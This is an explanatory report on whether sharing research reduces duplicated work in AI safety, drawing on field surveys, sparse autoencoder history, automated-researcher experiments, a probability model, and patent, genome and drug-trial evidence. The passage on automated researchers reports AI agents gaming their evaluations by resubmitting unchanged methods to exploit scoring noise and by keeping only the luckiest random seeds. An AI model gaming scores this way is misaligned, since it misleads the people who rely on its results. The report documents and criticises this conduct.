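# Information sharing and duplicated work in AI safety research

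## What is information sharing in AI safety, and what counts as duplicated work?

AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intended), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and safeguards such as filters and monitors. Information sharing means passing methods, results, failures or warnings to other researchers, in public or within a limited group. A common argument for sharing more is that researchers who cannot see each other's work will sometimes waste effort by doing the same work twice.

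### Who does the research

No single institution runs the field. The safety papers collected for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) came from companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, from university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The size of the field depends on who counts as a safety researcher. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), 67 active organisations employed about 600 full-time technical staff in September 2025. Anthropic had 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and several of the organisations were one person. A commenter from the Berkeley centre objected that the count misses academics who do safety work without the label, and said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.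 ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from a data project at Georgetown University, counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, under a definition that includes algorithmic fairness and data poisoning. AI systems now do some of the research too. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had found better remedies for a set of ten alignment failures than 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours for the task.

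Suppose a company team, a university group and a researcher working alone all want a way to tell when a model is lying. The company team may build a detector, use it on its own models and never write it up, because writing takes time or the company would rather keep the method private. The university group sends its paper to a conference. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a 2025 article in the magazine Transformer, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the nonprofit Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The lone researcher posts on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish first but which some established academics hold in low regard. All three could be competent and well read and still not learn of each other's work.

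Something similar has happened across interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how a "mechanistic" interpretability community formed separately from the language-processing researchers who were already studying the insides of models. Some of the older group told Transformer that the newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. These claims come from one side of a rivalry, and nobody in the article gives a count of such cases.

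News also travels by word of mouth, which mostly helps people who live near the big companies. Safe Superintelligence, which has an estimated 50 employees and $3 billion in funding, is an extreme example of a company that shares little. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) found that its public output consisted of a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants.

### Neighbouring ideas

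Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. It differs from safety research in its purpose, but other people can use a finding for purposes its discoverer didn't intend. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers intended it as an alignment technique. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, recounts that it also made language models usable as chatbots, and that the profits from chatbots paid for more capability research. Interpretability research can also serve both purposes, since a researcher who understands how a model works may see how to improve it. Capability spillover is the gain in AI capabilities that results from publishing safety research.

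Transparency means disclosing to outsiders what an organisation builds, tests and does about risk. It overlaps with sharing research, but a company can do one without the other. For example, it can publish the conditions under which it would halt a release while keeping all its research methods private, or publish a method in full without disclosing how its own models behave.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people in the safety community disagreed. She pointed to a thorough paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which was already circulating and appeared in a journal in 2017. Bostrom wrote that openness is "not a binary variable", and he judged it by what was being disclosed. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did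 not lead to too much openness of other kinds. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, and thought openness about a system's capabilities had mixed effects. He worried most about openness of science and source code, which could narrow the gap between competing developers.

Whether to release a model's weights is a separate debate, because a release gives others a working system rather than research knowledge, and a developer can share either without the other. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without its developer seeing. Much of the argument in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is therefore about monitoring and responding to misuse.

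### What researchers share, and with whom

Researchers can share untested ideas, methods, code, data and results. They can also share failures (methods that did not work), incidents (occasions when a system caused harm or escaped its limits) and plans for what to work on next. Shared code saves other researchers engineering work, and a failure report may save them the whole project. If two teams start the same project in the same month, one team's finished result comes too late to warn the other, which could have learned of the overlap only from a shared plan or a conversation.

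The audience matters as much as the content. Anyone can read a paper or forum post, including people who want to build more capable systems. A draft can go to a trusted group, and a warning can go to a government institute. Competitors can also tell each other things they would not tell the public. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of the agreement does not appear to cover techniques for dealing with those threats, so as far as outsiders can tell, it covers warnings more than research.

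### Four kinds of repeated work

Duplication is wasteful when a team repeats work that it would have skipped or changed had it known of the earlier work, and the repeat yields too little. Both conditions are needed because teams repeat work for several reasons, some of them good.

**Unknowing parallel work** occurs when researchers do the same work without knowing about each other's. A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, ideally one per concept, with only a few active at a time. Because of the pressure to keep few features active, a feature for "words that start with E" may stop responding to "elephant" if the elephant feature already covers that word. In December 2024, Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* proposed fixing this by training nested sets of features, with small sets inside larger ones. The smallest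 set must represent the model's activity on its own, so it keeps the general concepts. A week later, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) independently proposed the same method under the same name. Both papers adapted a published technique already named after the Russian nesting doll, which probably explains the shared name.

The second project tested the same method as the first, but it still added evidence. Nabeshima had tested the method on an artificial example and a small four-layer language model. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda tested it on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger Google model, and measured the "elephant" fault at a rate of about 0.03, against roughly 0.29 for large autoencoders of the type they used for comparison. They called the overlap "a natural replication in both directions", though they had reason to view it favorably, having just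 discovered that Nabeshima was a week ahead of them. The two efforts then merged, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presented the method jointly. An earlier conversation would presumably have saved some engineering, but nobody recorded how much.

Researchers sometimes duplicate work by repeating a failure that was never published. A team might spend two months on a way of catching deceptive answers, find that it does not work and move on without writing anything. The next year, another team might try the same idea. This is the clearest form of waste and also the hardest to observe, since neither team leaves a record. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a public register of experiments, partly so that researchers could "avoid all trying the same bad idea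 first". Its author ends up doubtful, because writing up failures takes time and readers learn almost nothing from a failure unless the people who failed were competent. Some researchers publish theirs anyway. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), by an independent researcher on sabbatical, describes abandoned projects that still had something to teach, though mostly negative results.

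In **deliberate replication**, a team repeats an earlier study it knows about to test whether the result holds. Peter and Søgaard (2025) came close to this in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, where they trained Matryoshka autoencoders again and compared them with an alternative that cuts one autoencoder down to smaller sizes. This was a comparison rather than a strict replication, but it did test someone else's method again. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that replication standards should be stricter because fast publication and weak checking leave policymakers unsure which AI risks deserve priority. More sharing should lead to more replication, since teams can only replicate studies they have seen.

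**Rebuilding a known method for in-house use.** Publishing a method removes only part of the work of rebuilding it. Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by reference to a written list of principles, but a competitor that wanted to use it would still have to choose principles, write training code and run the training on its own model. Secrecy adds to this work. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that if companies do not share, "each lab needs their own copy of each distinct research team". The essay also notes a possible benefit of rebuilding, that people who have built a technique themselves understand it better and may fit it into products better. Bostrom draws a similar point from economics, that companies do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill needed to keep up with the state of the art.

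### The claim that sharing prevents waste

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together for a conference at Asilomar in California. The conference produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed. The fourth, headed "Research Culture", is that AI researchers and developers should have "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency".

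The principle does not mention duplication, but the institute's commentary on it does. In *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) observed that even competitors often cooperate on problems that "would otherwise result in duplicated costs and wasted time". She was generalising about business and research, and gave no figures for AI. She also noted that the principle does not distinguish between collaborating on safety and collaborating on AI development. The distinction matters because reducing duplicated work in AI research as a whole also speeds up capability research. Bostrom was discussing AI research in general when he wrote that less secrecy would reduce duplicated effort.

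Everyone Conn interviewed supported the principle, but most had doubts about putting it into practice. Susan Craw, a computing professor, expected it to work better in universities than in companies with a competitive advantage to protect. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, thought there was no AI community that could have a culture, only "a Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities". Shahar Avin, who studies existential risk, was more hopeful and saw open publication becoming a norm among companies. But according to Transformer, companies including OpenAI and DeepMind placed tighter limits on what their staff could publish from around 2022.

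The argument for sharing now has to hold for a field where much of the work is private. It depends on four conditions, any of which could fail: teams repeat work because they cannot see what others have done, the repeats add too little to justify the resources they use, sharing can prevent them, and the people freed move to something more useful. *On closed-door AI safety research* restates the argument for present conditions. It adds that secrecy may also leave gaps, because outsiders who have to guess what companies are doing may neglect obvious problems in the mistaken belief that some company must be working on them. The essay describes parts of its argument as speculative and relies on conversations with current and former employees.

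The main objections to sharing are that it can give useful techniques to people building more capable systems, deprive a company of an advantage it paid for, and intensify the race between developers until none of them can risk pausing for safety. Some repetition is also worth the extra work, because independent teams can catch each other's mistakes, while teams that share everything may all pursue the same idea and build in the same flaw.

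## How much AI safety work is duplicated, and how much of that is waste?

Nobody has measured how often AI safety researchers duplicate each other's work. Measuring this would require a list of projects, including those that teams dropped without publishing, and no such list exists. It would also require judging, for each overlapping pair, whether the later team would have done something else had it known about the earlier project. The evidence is indirect: surveys of who works on what, counts of papers by topic, a few cases with recorded dates, and, since 2026, experiments in which AI agents do safety research side by side and log every attempt.

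### Surveys and paper counts

In 2023 a researcher posting as Gavin published an index of all the live technical safety agendas that he and his collaborators could find. He complained that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why", and that people couldn't tell abandoned projects from renamed ones. He included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He left out secret work, didn't look for academics who never call their work alignment, and expected the post to contain more than ten false claims. This is one insider's testimony, and it shows that conditions favored duplication but not that any occurred. Newcomers choosing a first project would probably have had even more trouble than the compilers in telling which agendas were active.

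The 2025 edition was far more systematic. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and a year of posts from the main forums. Language models filtered the roughly 3,300 candidate links, then people went through what remained by hand. About 800 links made the final review, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Most of that rise must come from more thorough searching, because the field grew by around 20% a year according to the same page, which would have turned 200 links into fewer than 300.

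The edition also has a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, which addresses part of the 2023 complaint. But it covers only public work and lists it by agenda. An agenda can span many papers and organisations, and two teams under the same one may be running quite different experiments. A researcher can use the edition to find people to ask, but not to learn whether someone has already tried a particular experiment and given up.

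Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, had funders in mind. They warned that funders who ignore what companies are likely to research "might waste resources by duplicating efforts". To help, they sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, giving each paper a single category. Four categories took 69 of the 80:

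- 31 papers on better ways of training models with human feedback
- 19 on mechanistic interpretability
- 10 on robustness, meaning good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs
- 9 on safety evaluations

The other areas had few papers. Power-seeking and honesty had three each, while unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and safety by design had two each. There was one paper on "model organisms", small models that researchers train to misbehave. The map included no papers on multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) or control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims). Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more on control if outsiders showed it was promising, but expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected without outside money.

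That map is now out of date, and one of its zeros was misleading even then. Google DeepMind had already published multi-agent work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. The search missed this work because it was limited to papers with certain words in their titles and first authors at the three companies. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that the zero understated what companies were doing. A funder who believed it might have paid for duplicate work while trying to prevent duplication. Unpublished company work would mislead funders in the same way, and nobody outside the companies can correct for it.

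*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives a newer count, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It found 255 company papers and 438 academic papers on safety and reliability, about 20% of the companies' generative AI papers and 14% of the academics'. Company work again clustered, this time in alignment and in testing and evaluation, with little on the safety of AI agents. The two counts use different categories and definitions, so the rise from 80 to 255 doesn't measure growth.

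These figures measure crowding. A count by topic can't show whether nineteen interpretability papers address nineteen different questions or the same question several times. Crowding does make duplication more likely, since two teams picking from a short list of popular problems will more often pick the same one.

Another hint comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which mapped co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations stay inside either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as social bias. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, about half of collaborations would stay inside one group, though the share would be higher if the groups were unequal. Researchers can read strangers' papers, but they are less likely to hear about strangers' plans and failures.

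### Two sparse autoencoder papers in 2023

The original use of sparse autoencoders on language models, before the Matryoshka refinement of 2024, is one case documented well enough to trace from start to finish.

Single neurons in a network often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic researchers in September 2022, suggested three ways to recover the concepts. One was dictionary learning, which looks for a long list of directions such that adding a few of them together reproduces any internal state.

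Researchers at the AI company Conjecture followed up on this within months. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* used an artificial dataset whose true features the team knew, and showed that a very simple autoencoder could recover them. Its acknowledgements include Trenton Bricken, who gave comments and later became first author of Anthropic's paper on the method, and Noa Nabeshima, who proposed the Matryoshka version two years later.

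The next results came out slowly. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describes new experiments from January and February 2023. They shared the slides that April in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* and explained that they had had little time for the project.

Others were meanwhile repeating the toy experiment. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* announced one replication and mentioned two more, by Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. The announced replication used rewritten code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Sharkey answered the replicators' questions, and another researcher gave them some of the code for generating the data.

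*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) reported in September 2023 that the method worked on real language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), from Anthropic, reported the same on 4 October.

The core of the method was identical. Both teams recorded a model's internal activity x while it read text, and trained a network with one hidden layer to produce a copy x̂ of it from a list of feature strengths c. Training minimised

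‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term penalizes differences between the copy and the original. The right-hand term penalizes having many features active, and α sets the strength of that penalty. Both teams used text from the Pile, a public collection, and found the resulting features easier to interpret than neurons.

They studied different parts of their models, and in different depth. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, the signal that passes from layer to layer, in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted when the feature would fire. They showed that editing a small number of features could change how a model completed a sentence about who gave a snack to whom. The method worked less well in the MLP layers, where a model does much of its processing. Many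 features there were dead, meaning they never fired. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to interpret.

Bricken and colleagues worked on such a layer, though in a much smaller model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion recorded activations, at least 160 times as many as the September paper used. During training they periodically reset dead features to match data that the autoencoder was copying badly. They tried dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and saw that broad features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the features weren't just an accident of one training run.

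So the second paper made substantial progress on a problem that the earlier one had left open, and it confirmed the main result on a different part of a different model. Anthropic also had Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, repeat the work on an open model, and the core results held. He found that the part of the autoencoder that detects a feature and the part that writes it back were only moderately similar. He concluded that researchers shouldn't force them to match, which Cunningham and colleagues had done in most of their experiments.

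Very little of this overlap looks like waste, and it had little to do with researchers not knowing about each other's work. Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report and repeated its experiment. Adam Jermyn, one of the core contributors at Anthropic, gave feedback on drafts of the September paper. Bricken and colleagues call that paper a "parallel investigation by our colleagues" and say that *Toy Models* motivated it, so sharing started the parallel work. The clearest avoidable duplication was rewriting Conjecture's private code, and nobody recorded how many hours that took.

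The case isn't typical, though. Teams mostly publish when something worked, so documented overlaps will tend to be the useful ones and exclude unpublished failures.

### Automated researchers that repeat each other

AI agents avoid this problem because they leave a log whether or not they succeed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work in parallel on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four known methods.

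In one setup, the team gave each agent its own vague starting direction, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In the other, the agents got no direction. To track repetition, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers computed the Shannon entropy across agents, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in a family. For nine agents, the entropy would be log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each worked in a different family, and zero if they all worked in the same one.

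When the agents had no assigned directions, the entropy quickly collapsed as they crowded into self-training and a few other ideas. Agents given directions stayed spread out and reached a score of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that the undirected agents made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

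These agents converged on similar approaches even though they had a shared forum and could download each other's code, which suggests that sharing doesn't always prevent duplication. A team can learn from a shared result what to skip, but the same result can also lead every team to pursue whatever looks promising. The agents' work stayed more varied when someone assigned them different starting points. Human researchers may converge less, since nine people have more varied habits than nine copies of one model, but they also read the same papers and chase the same successes.

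In early trials, Wen and colleagues got better results by copying all findings into each agent's workspace than by offering a searchable database, though they didn't test this at full scale. Agents that could browse the findings came across relevant results they wouldn't have known to search for.

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures mentioned earlier. It assigned a team of five agents to each failure, again with a shared forum, and the agents converged even more than before. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.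 This time, though, a wider range of ideas wasn't associated with better scores, and having human researchers give each agent a different direction didn't help.

The agents varied the data and the details of training, so a high share in one family doesn't mean that they kept running the same experiment. But some did repeat themselves. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. This is the worst kind of duplication because it makes the record less accurate.

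The same study has the only direct test of sharing. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. This suggests that sharing helps, but each figure comes from a single run. In a parallel test, the baseline before the literature review was removed was 29.4%, so the two tests' baselines differ by about as much as the scores with and without the forum.

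### What a second team adds

A small model helps explain why repetition hurt in one experiment and not in the other. Suppose an approach to a safety problem is sound with probability q = 0.4 and otherwise unsound. A competent attempt at a sound approach succeeds with probability r = 0.7, and an attempt at an unsound approach never succeeds.

One team then succeeds with probability qr = 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. If a second team tries the same approach, the pair can succeed only if the approach is sound and at least one of them carries it out properly:

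q[1 − (1 − r)²] = 0.4 × (1 − 0.3²) = 36.4%

If the second team tries a different approach, the pair fails only if both separate attempts fail:

1 − (1 − qr)² = 1 − 0.72² = 48.2%

The second team adds about 8 percentage points if it duplicates the first team's work and 20 if it doesn't. Duplication therefore reduces the gain by 12 points, but the repeat is still useful because the first team might have carried out a good idea badly.

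With r = 0.2, so that even a sound approach usually fails in practice, the picture changes.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One team succeeds | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| At least one of two teams succeeds, same approach | 36.4% | 14.4% |
| At least one of two teams succeeds, independent approaches | 48.2% | 15.4% |
| Chance that an approach is sound after one failed attempt | 16.7% | 34.8% |

Duplication now lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. When execution is that unreliable, a second attempt at the same idea is nearly as good as an attempt at a new one. In general, the reduction is the difference between the two formulas, q(1 − q)r², which grows with the square of r and is largest when q is one half. If researchers already know whether an approach works, q(1 − q) is close to zero and diversifying gains almost nothing.

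This may be why the two agent experiments disagree. Nobody knew which family of methods would work for weak-to-strong training, but the literature on sycophancy already pointed to a method that worked. The five agents refining that method therefore lost little by ignoring alternatives. Neither study tested this explanation.

The values of q and r are illustrative, and the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the two approaches are equally promising and that whether one is sound is independent of whether the other is. If both rest on the same mistaken idea about how AI models work, trying the second protects less against failure than the model implies. It also assumes that two teams using the same approach make mistakes independently. Copies of one AI model, or people sharing a codebase, may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, the second attempt adds nothing, and the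 chance that at least one team succeeds stays at 28%. Finally, the model assumes that the teams cost the same, that a success is unmistakable, and that the only goal is to have at least one.

Reporting failures also has value in this model. A team can fail because it botched a sound approach, which has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or because the approach was unsound, which has probability 0.6. After one failure, the chance that the approach is sound falls from 40% to 16.7% (0.12 / 0.72). A second team that doesn't hear of the failure and tries the same approach has a 12% chance of success, compared with 28% if it hears and switches to a different approach.

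With r = 0.2, the same report lowers the chance only to 34.8%, and switching gains one point. This fits the earlier concern about a register of experiments, that a failure may not teach readers much unless competent people did the work. A useful failure report therefore needs enough detail for a reader to judge how good the attempt was.

The 16-point gain from switching also requires that the second team would otherwise have chosen the failed approach, and nobody knows how often that is true. If teams pick at random among ten equally attractive approaches, it happens one time in ten, and the expected gain from a failure report falls to about 1.6 points. If half of all teams would choose the same obvious idea, the expected gain is about 8 points. Failure reports could be a minor convenience or one of the easiest improvements available, depending on the duplication rate, and results from the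 undirected agents suggest that crowding can be severe.

### Repeats as checks and as training

Defenders of duplication reply that repeating work not only offers another chance of success but also checks the result and trains the people who do it. The basic model leaves out the value of checking because it assumes that every success is real. Actual research results are less trustworthy. Some of the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and human researchers can fool themselves in similar ways.

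Suppose, again as an illustration, that an unsound approach appears to succeed 10% of the time. After one reported success, the chance that the approach is sound is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.06), or 82%. If an independent team repeats the work, that chance rises to 97% if they succeed and drops to 61% if they fail. The difference between 82% and 97% could easily justify a second team for a method that a company is about to rely on to catch a deceptive model, but it probably doesn't for a minor result that nobody will build on.

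The check works only if the second team could have avoided the first team's error. Running the same code on the same benchmark may reproduce a flaw along with the result. Nanda's replication was stronger because he trained on a different model with his own code.

For duplicated work to serve as a check, someone also has to compare the two results. A team that knowingly replicates a study does this routinely. Two teams that overlap by accident get this benefit only if both publish, as happened with Matryoshka autoencoders. If two companies privately run the same experiment and get opposite answers, each goes on believing its own. Checking is therefore a good argument for replication and a fair one for parallel work that is eventually published, but it gives little support to secrecy, which prevents the comparison.

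The training value of repeated work is harder to weigh, because nobody has measured how much researchers learn from it. Cunningham is one encouraging example from the sparse autoencoder case. Bricken and colleagues name him among those who partly replicated the Conjecture report, and he went on to be first author of the September paper. That paper's acknowledgements credit MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, with helping him greatly. This kind of practice can take little computing power, since a typical training run for the paper took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

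But a beginner learns at least as much from repeating a study whose result is known, because they know to look for a mistake if their own result differs. Someone who unknowingly repeats an unpublished failure also gets practice, but has no result to compare against and may spend months wondering whether the problem was the idea or their own ability.

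## What happened in other fields when research was disclosed earlier?

The only direct test of sharing in AI safety compares one run of AI agents with another. Patents, genetics and drug development offer far bigger tests. In each field, a law or contract changed how soon outsiders could see or use research, and economists compared work on either side of the change. Most of their results favour earlier disclosure, but drug companies seem to have responded to more openness by slowing down and waiting for each other's results.

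### Patents published after 18 months

The US patent office kept applications filed before 29 November 2000 secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, and it never published those that failed. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, the office publishes later applications 18 months after filing unless the inventor opts out, which requires giving up patent protection abroad. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) recounts that Congress complained that the old secrecy "causes duplicative research and wasted developmental expenditures", while 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose early publication as harmful to inventors.

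Years later, *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) first tested Congress's theory by counting duplicated claims. When an examiner rejects a claim as obvious or not new, the examiner names the earlier patent that makes it so. Lück and colleagues counted how many such rejections each patent caused. If rivals read published applications and avoid claiming the same inventions, a patent filed just after the law took effect should cause fewer rejections than one filed just before.

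They made the comparison in three ways, using the decisions of both American and European examiners.

| Comparison | Fall in US rejections | Fall in European rejections |
|---|---|---|
| US-only patents filed in the month after the law took effect, against the month before | 9.9–13.3% | 5.4–10.2% |
| US patents against European applications for the same invention | no data | 7.2–7.3% |
| US-only patents against US patents also filed abroad, before and after | 3.7–4.5% | 2.9–4.0% |

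The estimates in the bottom row are lowest partly because the comparison group changed too. Patents with foreign counterparts also caused fewer rejections after the law, so this method picks up only the extra fall among US-only patents. (The paper's own summary gives a top figure of 14.3%, but that appears to be a logarithmic coefficient, which converts to 13.3%.)

About 15% of US-only applicants opted out and kept their applications secret. Lück and colleagues matched these patents to similar ones from before the law and found no significant change in rejections, as one would expect if publication caused the fall in rejections among published applications.

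Rejected claims are an imperfect measure of duplicated projects, because a company might do all the research, discover a rival's application and decide not to file. Lück and colleagues allow for this by giving a range for the benefit. Their lower bound assumes that research didn't change and that the only saving was the time inventors, lawyers and examiners would have spent on roughly 490,000 more US rejection letters over nine years. Their upper bound assumes that companies moved 5% to 10% of their research spending to something new, which would be worth billions of dollars a year. They think the real figure is "surely lower" than the upper bound. Total research spending didn't fall, so any benefit came from companies spending the money differently.

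Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half on average (two years in their working paper). To see how other inventors used the published applications, they compared 316,563 US patents with European "twins" covering the same inventions. The European office already published applications at 18 months, so the twins indicate what would have happened without the US change. After the law, US patents gained 14.7% more citations over ten years than their twins did, and the first citations came 25% to 29% sooner. This probably understates the effect, because anyone willing to search the European files could already read about these inventions. Citations within three years fell slightly, so the gain took time to build up.

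They also measured whether inventors moved away from each other's territory. Each patent i has a list Nᵢ of its shares in 7,154 technology groups, and the similarity of two patents is

Nᵢ · Nⱼ / (‖Nᵢ‖ ‖Nⱼ‖)

which is 1 if they have the same mix of groups and 0 if they have none in common. Hegde and colleagues compared each patent with those that other inventors filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. Near the top of the range, at the 95th percentile, similarity fell by 2.1%. At the median it rose by 12%. Inventors seem to have avoided near-copies while borrowing more from work further away. The fall is small, and the groups are coarse enough that two quite different inventions can look identical. The rise at the median also has a less welcome reading, that the typical patent came to resemble its neighbours more. A simpler before-and-after comparison in the same paper found that patents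 became slightly less original after the law.

Early publication doesn't seem to have discouraged research. The law sped up publication most in fields with the longest waits for a patent, and companies in those fields raised research spending by about 4% for each additional 16 months or so of acceleration. Publication also helped inventors find customers. Hegde and Luo (2018) found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that companies licensed biomedical inventions about ten months sooner.

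Unlike most researchers, though, patent applicants could later claim royalties from anyone who used their invention after it was published but before the patent office granted the patent.

### Genes that nobody could freely use

The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The previous US policy had allowed six months. The laboratories wanted to encourage further research, and possibly to discourage others from patenting genes. Their agreement became known as the Bermuda Principles.

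Celera, a private company, started sequencing in 1999 and released a draft genome in 2001 with restrictions on its use. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for free in non-commercial research. But users couldn't pass the data on, and a company that wanted to build a product on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. They knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003, which would end Celera's hold on those genes. But according to Craig Venter, who led Celera, the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it".

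Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this arrangement to test how the restrictions affected later research. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for a time. By 2009, these genes had an average of 1.2 scientific papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

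The public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, so Celera's genes may simply have been less interesting. Williams therefore followed the same genes over time, and found that the number of papers rose in the first year after a gene became free. She then compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict the year it was freed. For the genes freed in 2003, the rise in papers came a year later. But knowledge of what those genes did still lagged behind at the end of the data, which suggests that researchers had not made up the progress lost during the extra year of restriction.

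Across her tests, Williams estimates a loss of roughly 20% to 30% of later research and product development. This is strong evidence about the effects of restricting use but weaker evidence about secrecy, because researchers could see Celera's data throughout. Strikingly, the number of academic papers fell even though academics could use the data for free. Companies may have held back because of transaction costs, such as the trouble of negotiating a licence without knowing what the other side's project is worth.

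Her results don't measure duplicated work, but the public project did a lot of it when it sequenced all of Celera's genes a second time, which released them. They also don't prove that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its deadline up from 2005 to 2003, which many observers credit to the competition.

### Failed drug trials

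The best evidence for publishing failures in AI safety research comes from drug development. A phase II trial is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and about two thirds of the drugs that reach this stage go no further. Companies generally announce when they drop a drug, so rivals developing similar drugs can react.

In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Krieger followed 10,639 phase II projects from 1997 to 2014, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one project. He compared projects whose rivals had announced a failure in the past two quarters with projects for the same disease that had been running as long but had received no such news. The effect depended on what the two drugs had in common:

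- If they shared both the disease and the biological mechanism, the rate at which companies dropped their own project rose by 109%.
- If they shared only the mechanism, it rose by 17%.
- If they shared only the disease, it barely changed on average.

So companies learned mainly whether a method works, and they learned most from failures close to their own projects. The typical project had about a 1.2% chance of being terminated in any quarter, so even doubling that chance leaves most projects running.

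In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that epacodastat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited epacodastat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

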